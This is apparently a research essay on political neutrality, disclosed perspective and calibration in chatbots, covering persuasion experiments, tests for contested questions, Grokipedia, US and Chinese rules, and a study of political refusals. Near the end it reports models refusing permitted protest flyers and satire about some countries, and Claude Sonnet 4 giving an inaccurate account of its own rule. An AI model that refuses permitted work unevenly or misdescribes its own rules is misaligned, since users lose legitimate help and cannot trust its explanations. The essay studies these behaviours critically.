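In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to make up evidence. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training text was skewed towards the views of the party they opposed.

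Orchinik and Rand tested warnings about intent in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that usually argued against their view.

| What people read beforehand | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote this | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change |
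| AI may show bias, despite efforts to balance it | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No significant change |
| ChatGPT's training text favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |
| AI can have motives, and someone may have prompted it to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |
| The same, plus which side this AI would argue | Orchinik and Rand | No significant difference from the row above |

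The percentages are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different topics, models and scales. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Whether such a reduction is good depends on whether the chatbot was right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, it argued for the view most economists hold, so the warning kept some people from correcting a mistaken belief. Among those who had firmly held that belief, 34.4% abandoned it when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

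DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people that ChatGPT leans left made it less persuasive, whether or not the mistaken belief it argued against fitted the person's party. This weakens the argument for declaring a perspective, which is that readers can correct for a lean if they know its direction. A Republican who supports rent control would expect a left-leaning chatbot to agree with her, so if ChatGPT argues against rent control, the warning ought to make its argument more convincing. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more.

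In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, too, stating the direction of the lean had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Both results suggest that people responded with general distrust and did not adjust for a particular lean, though neither study had enough participants to rule out a small adjustment.

A real declaration would also differ from these warnings because it would have to give everyone the same message. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. If a developer reported a left-wing lean, Democrats might become less wary on learning that the chatbot leaned their way. People might also trust a chatbot more if it disclosed its own lean, as they might trust a salesperson who mentions a product's faults.

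He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a chatbot that showed signs of a political lean without stating it. The 705 participants used it to check news headlines. It drew on either left-wing or right-wing news sites and marked its sources in blue or red. Participants' trust in the headlines moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when its lean differed from their own politics or the verdict was wrong. Politics made a difference only in some cases. For example, a chatbot that leaned towards the opposing side was less effective at raising participants' trust in a true headline from that side.

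Readers may be better at checking a label against a text than at noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, people who read unbiased articles labelled as biased did not see more bias in them, and they doubted the label. They could check the label because they had the whole article, but a short answer doesn't show what it omits.

### Do stated doubts help people rely on the right answers?

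In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues studied the gap between what language models know and what people think the models know. Honest statements of confidence should narrow that gap if readers then rely more on answers that are more likely to be correct.

People respond to how confident an answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". They chose between using the answer and looking it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded answers than on weak or moderate ones. Relying on strong wording helps them only if the model uses it when it is likely to be right, and models are often overconfident. Most people also have no political stake in these geography questions, so they may respond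 differently to confident answers on contested ones.

A caveat attached to every answer is much less useful. DiGiuseppe and Robison told one group that AI systems may be biased despite efforts at balance, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This made a difference of only about 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Such a caveat is probably true, but it has no resolution in the forecasting sense, because it doesn't distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

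Orchinik and Rand's general warning was just as unspecific, yet it worked. It mentioned motives and manipulation, which may alarm people more than the possibility of bias. Their chatbot also argued about contested political attitudes instead of correcting mistakes about economics, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

People can also use a known error rate selectively. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70% of the time, close to experts' assessment of the best systems then. But their beliefs after seeing its corrections still depended heavily on their original positions. The researchers suggest that the expected errors gave people an excuse to ignore corrections they disliked. If a chatbot says it is 75% confident that a $17 minimum wage would cost jobs, opponents of the increase may remember that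 figure, while supporters may remember the 25% chance that the chatbot is wrong.

This belief was about the system's overall accuracy, not the probability of a particular claim. The experiment with images of blood cells did use a separate probability for each case, but neither study shows how people use calibrated probabilities on a political question.

Developers also have to decide whether to give odds in numbers or words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should partly imitate how people express doubt, because readers would find that more intuitive and trustworthy. But readers could trust a chatbot that sounds like a careful expert more than its accuracy justifies, so developers would need to test whether its phrasing matches how often it is right.

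### An experiment that compares the claims

None of these experiments attaches all three claims to the same answers. A future experiment could do so with short answers about the minimum wage and several other questions that mix facts and values, changing only the claim beneath each answer.

| Group | Line beneath the answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison | "I wrote this answer in November." |
| Neutrality | "This answer favours neither side." |
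| Perspective | "Outside testers found that I favour higher pay in 70% of questions like this one." |
| Calibration | "I am 75% confident that a $17 minimum would cost jobs. About 75% of the economic claims I make with that confidence prove true." |

The comparison group needs a line too, because any extra sentence might make an answer seem more careful.

Researchers should show each line under three versions of the answer: one balanced and accurate, one accurate but missing one side's best argument, and one balanced but containing a wrong figure. The neutrality line would be true of some answers and false of others, so researchers could see whether people trusted it equally in both cases. They would have to tell anyone who saw a false statement the truth at the end.

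The researchers would measure people's views on the minimum wage before the answer, just after it and a month later. They should also ask about specific claims in the answer, some true and some false, because a smaller change in attitude could mean either better judgment or blanket distrust:

discernment = share of true claims people accept − share of false claims people accept

Suppose people who see the comparison line accept 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 20 points. If another line lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, it reduces the chatbot's influence but leaves discernment at 20 points. If a line lowers them to 78% and 30% instead, discernment rises to 48 points.

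A measure of discernment wouldn't detect a missing argument, so participants should also say which side the answer favoured and what it left out. The researchers could record whether people opened a source or asked for the other side's case, to see whether a line changed what they did as well as what they said.

Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label to detect a three-point difference in attitudes. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting two points, roughly the effect of Orchinik and Rand's warnings, would take 500 × (3/2)² = 1,125 people per group. Testing four lines with three versions of the answer would take 12 groups, or 13,500 people, which is less than a fifth of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

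The results should be reported separately for supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage. If the perspective line made opponents more careful and supporters less careful, the average could show no effect.

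## Who decides which questions count as contested?

The line "This answer favours neither side" makes sense under an answer about the minimum wage, but under one about whether vaccines cause autism, it would suggest that there are two sides worth weighing. So someone has to decide whether a question is open before a model claims anything about its answer. A developer that wants neutrality depends on this decision to know when to give both sides, and one that declares a perspective depends on it to know when "that is only my perspective" is an excuse. Even testers who score calibration have to decide which claims have a known answer.

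### Tests from the classroom

Teachers face the same decision, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. Under the simplest test, a question is open if many people disagree about it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a version of this test for schools. They want students to discuss issues that are currently on ballots, in courts and in legislatures, because students will soon have to vote on them. But under this test, any falsehood becomes an open question once enough people believe it.

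Testers could instead count a question as contested only if experts disagree about it. A popular mistake then wouldn't make a question contested, but someone has to choose the experts, and some questions may not have any.

Robert Dearden proposed a different standard in 1981, and Michael Hand defended it in 2008 as the epistemic criterion. According to *The Controversy Over Controversies* (Warnick and Smith, 2014), a matter is controversial under this criterion when people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Hand thinks schools exist largely to teach people to believe things for good reasons, so a teacher who presents a settled matter as open is failing at the job. Because the criterion depends on the arguments and not on how many people accept them, moral questions can also count as settled. In 2007 Hand concluded that the arguments against homosexuality failed,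 and he argued that schools should teach that it is morally acceptable even though many people disagreed.

| Question | Do many people disagree? | Do experts disagree? | Can people reasonably hold either view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the extra pay worth any lost jobs? | Yes | Yes, but their data can't settle it | Yes |
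| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | It depends on who counts as an expert | Probably |

Only the public test gives the wrong result on vaccines. About a quarter of American adults have told pollsters that the measles vaccine definitely or probably causes autism, which by most standards is enough disagreement for the question to count as contested.

Abortion is a harder case for the expert test. Doctors can say how safe the procedure is, but not whether a fetus has a right to life. If moral philosophers are the experts, the question looks nearly settled, since about 82% of the philosophers in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers considered a first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. Economists are much more divided over how the minimum wage affects jobs, so by a count of experts abortion is the more settled question. Few developers would want a chatbot to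 act on that. Agreement among philosophers may partly reflect who becomes a philosopher, and nobody can check their view against an outcome.

Under the epistemic criterion, abortion is probably an open question, because many people who reject one side's premises would still not call those premises irrational. But some committed people on both sides would call the other side's premises irrational, so people would disagree about whether the question is open as well as about the answer.

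Philosophers who like the criterion still want to limit it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps it for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. Others would apply it only within the range of views that politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. Hand most recently answered critics in *Revisited* (2026). Warnick and Smith argue for flexibility, including "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher supports a conclusion but keeps the discussion open. A chatbot could do the same on questions where one side has the better evidence but the other still has a serious case.

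A language model could also describe the kind of dispute instead of calling the question open or closed. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarized by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disagreements between experts and the public from disagreements among experts alone. A parent who learns that the vaccine dispute is between researchers and part of the public can see why it seems controversial without being told that the evidence is balanced.

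### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia's editors mostly ask how much space each view deserves. Their neutral point of view policy requires an article to cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Under this rule, called due weight, a view's popularity with editors or the public doesn't count.

In 2003 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales gave a rule of thumb for deciding which views to include. If most people in a field hold a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent supporters. A view held by a tiny minority generally doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about that view. Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore contains no debate about whether the planet is flat.

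The rule works well for the minimum wage's effect on jobs, where economists on both sides publish in respectable journals. It also works for vaccines, since an article can say that researchers investigated the claimed link to autism and rejected it. On abortion, it can help editors decide how much space to give each argument, but not which argument is right. The rule also depends heavily on which sources are considered reliable, and Elon Musk's main complaint is about that choice. He considers Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and in October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative.

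*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
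|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Every judge, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral than Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties with liberal positions on LGBT rights and immigration, but less strongly.

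The bias ratings depended far more on the judge than on the encyclopedia. Claude rated 65% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, while DeepSeek rated only 10% that way. Agreement among the four judges was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.67 that Forum AI required of its human experts. The results therefore support the ranking of the two encyclopedias much better than any claim about how biased either one is.

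Using Wikipedia's own definition of neutrality might favour Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the models that rated the articles have probably learned from Wikipedia and may have absorbed its idea of neutrality. No human checked the ratings. The models also read each article without its references, so they could assess its tone but had little basis for judging due weight. For example, a long passage about a minister's fraud conviction may sound hostile but still be in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources.

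### How balance misleads

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the news articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasized the human contribution. Meanwhile, climate scientists were increasingly confident that humans were responsible.

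Equal attention was easier to defend in 1988 than in 2002, because the evidence had become much stronger by then, but reporters kept the same habit. Maxwell Boykoff later found that the problem had largely disappeared from American newspapers by 2006. A model trained on newspapers from both periods has learned from many articles that treat the question as open and many that treat it as closed, so its developer can't rely on the average of them.

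The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how balanced presentation affects readers in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He used opinions from a panel of economists who nearly all agreed on some issues, such as the advantages of a carbon tax, but were split on others, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. One group of participants saw how many economists took each side, and another saw the same numbers plus a comment from one economist on each side.

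Even when they had the full count, people who read the comments saw less difference between the near-unanimous issues and the divided ones. They also saw less agreement overall, and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy.

A chatbot that quotes one researcher on each side and adds "most experts agree with the first" may therefore still mislead. Giving each view space in proportion to its support isn't practical in a short answer, because if 3% of researchers dissent, a 150-word reply would give them four or five words. It would be better to state the consensus and its basis, and to explain the dissenting view only when the user asks about it or is likely to meet it elsewhere. None of this applies to the value part of the minimum-wage question, which has no correct answer that equal treatment could obscure, unless some moral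 views are contrary to reason, as Hand believes.

### What the US government requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

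Parts of all three claims appear here. Neutrality is the rule, but a vendor can comply by disclosing its model's ideological judgments, for example through its system prompt or test results. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is a loose version of calibration.

The order also takes sides on some contested questions. Its complaint that an image generator changed the race of the Founding Fathers is hard to dispute. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it says distort AI when developers incorporate them. Informed people disagree about how much either explains, so an agency that treated both as false would be treating as settled a question that experts still study.

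The procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is more cautious. It repeats the order's two principles but omits the reference to diversity programmes from the second. Agencies must ask vendors for their rules of acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for bias tests, and for instructions about information that is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". The guidance doesn't list the questions that fit this description, so in practice vendors decide which ones do and agencies review the vendors' documentation.

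Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on to its own buyers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. A revised draft kept the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Technology companies objected to this and other terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking, incorporating some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It takes effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo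 to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The budget office's guidance separately requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models, whatever the GSA clause requires.

These rules cover only what the government buys. The US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2026), has proposed a policy that would also cover ordinary chatbots, and took comments until 31 July. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company might break the law by secretly training a model to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. The company could avoid liability by truthfully disclosing the model's aims, but only if the disclosures were prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect. That would be hard to do, since some of the warnings in the persuasion experiments had little effect on readers.

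### Rules that cross borders

The Chinese government decides far more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers serving the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard added a test, for which providers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A developer can't pass by avoiding politics, because the model has to discuss some sensitive subjects in an acceptable way.

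Legal restrictions may also affect people they don't cover. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compares five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, repeated each five times, and collected 13,524 responses.

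| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| An argument for violence, or a satirical poem about it | 94% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The figures for several other models are less certain because the rates in the report's text don't match those in its table on Taiwan. Someone apparently swapped the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models and of the two OpenAI models.

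Chinese rules can't fully explain the gap, since Anthropic and Meta are American companies and the gap also appeared for Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Local law can't fully explain it either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The models may have learned from their training text that some subjects are sensitive. Some refusals mentioned danger to the user. That concern makes some sense for a flyer, because the prompt described a protest in the country concerned and the models probably had no information that the user was in Australia, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick.

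The models also described their own rules inaccurately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and explained, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the model applied the same rule to everyone.

Whether a chatbot treats a question as contested can also depend on the language in which it is asked. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT, when asked in English, said China is not generally considered a democracy, but when asked in Chinese, said the answer depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, so a chatbot may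 treat a question as contested or settled without anyone having decided that it should.

### Who should have the final word?

Developers already decide which questions count as contested whenever they write rules or choose training examples, and they can correct a mistake quickly. But they have interests of their own. For example, a company that sells AI to schools may treat the benefits of classroom software as settled.

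Experts are the natural choice to decide which factual questions are contested. They know which studies are sound, and they can reopen a question when the evidence changes. The main objection is that agreement within a profession can come from shared assumptions, which is why Longino wanted criticism from outside. Experts may also be tempted to extend their authority from estimating the size of an effect to saying what the government should do about it.

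Leaving the decision to the public would give the most weight to the people who have to live with the policy. This suits disputes over values, in which each person's priorities matter, but works badly for disputes over facts, as the vaccine question shows. Majorities can also treat a question as settled when a minority has good reason to raise it, as they did for a long time with votes for women.

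Laws have the advantage that, at least in democracies, citizens can challenge them in court and vote out the people who wrote them. But in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Governments are parties to many of the disputes that chatbots discuss, and their positions can change with an election. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although researchers had repeatedly looked for a link and found none. A chatbot that followed the official position would have immediately begun treating the question as open again. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers the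 FTC's fear of deceptive companies speculative and the Oversight Board's findings a real problem.

No single group is the right judge of whether a question like the minimum wage is contested, because the question is partly empirical and partly about values. For the effect on jobs, the best test is the epistemic criterion, applied by experts and open to objections from outsiders. For the value part, persistent disagreement among informed people should normally be enough to keep the question open, though a few moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, are closed even if some people dissent. The law is more useful for requiring companies to disclose their tests than for supplying the answers. Developers would still have to apply the tests, and they would make mistakes.

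### Saying which test a model used

A model could explain its decision in a sentence or two when a user asks, or when a reader might otherwise misunderstand. On vaccines and autism, it could say:

> I treat this as settled because large studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none. Many people believe there is one, but I am going by the evidence here rather than by how many people disagree.

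On the minimum wage, it would need to give two reasons:

> I treat the effect on jobs as open because economists who study it get conflicting results. Whether the extra pay is worth any lost jobs is open because it depends on values that data can't settle.

And on abortion:

> I treat this question as open because people who accept the same medical facts disagree about the moral status of a fetus, and I think reasonable people can hold either view. I am not basing this on a poll or on the law where you live.

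Critics can dispute these statements. An economist could argue that the evidence on jobs is now one-sided, and an opponent of abortion could reply that abortion isn't an open question. If the law or a government request has shaped an answer, the model should say so and name the country, as the Oversight Board recommends.

Claude's explanation to the would-be critic of Erdoğan shows why a model shouldn't make up its test on the spot. The developer should publish the tests it trains the model to use, with a dated list of borderline questions and the reasons for each decision. Outsiders could then check whether the model follows those tests. They might request the same flyer about two leaders, or ask the same question in two languages. They could also ask about two false beliefs with equally strong evidence against them, one popular on the left and the other on the right. If the model calls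 one false and the other a matter of debate, it is not applying the published test.
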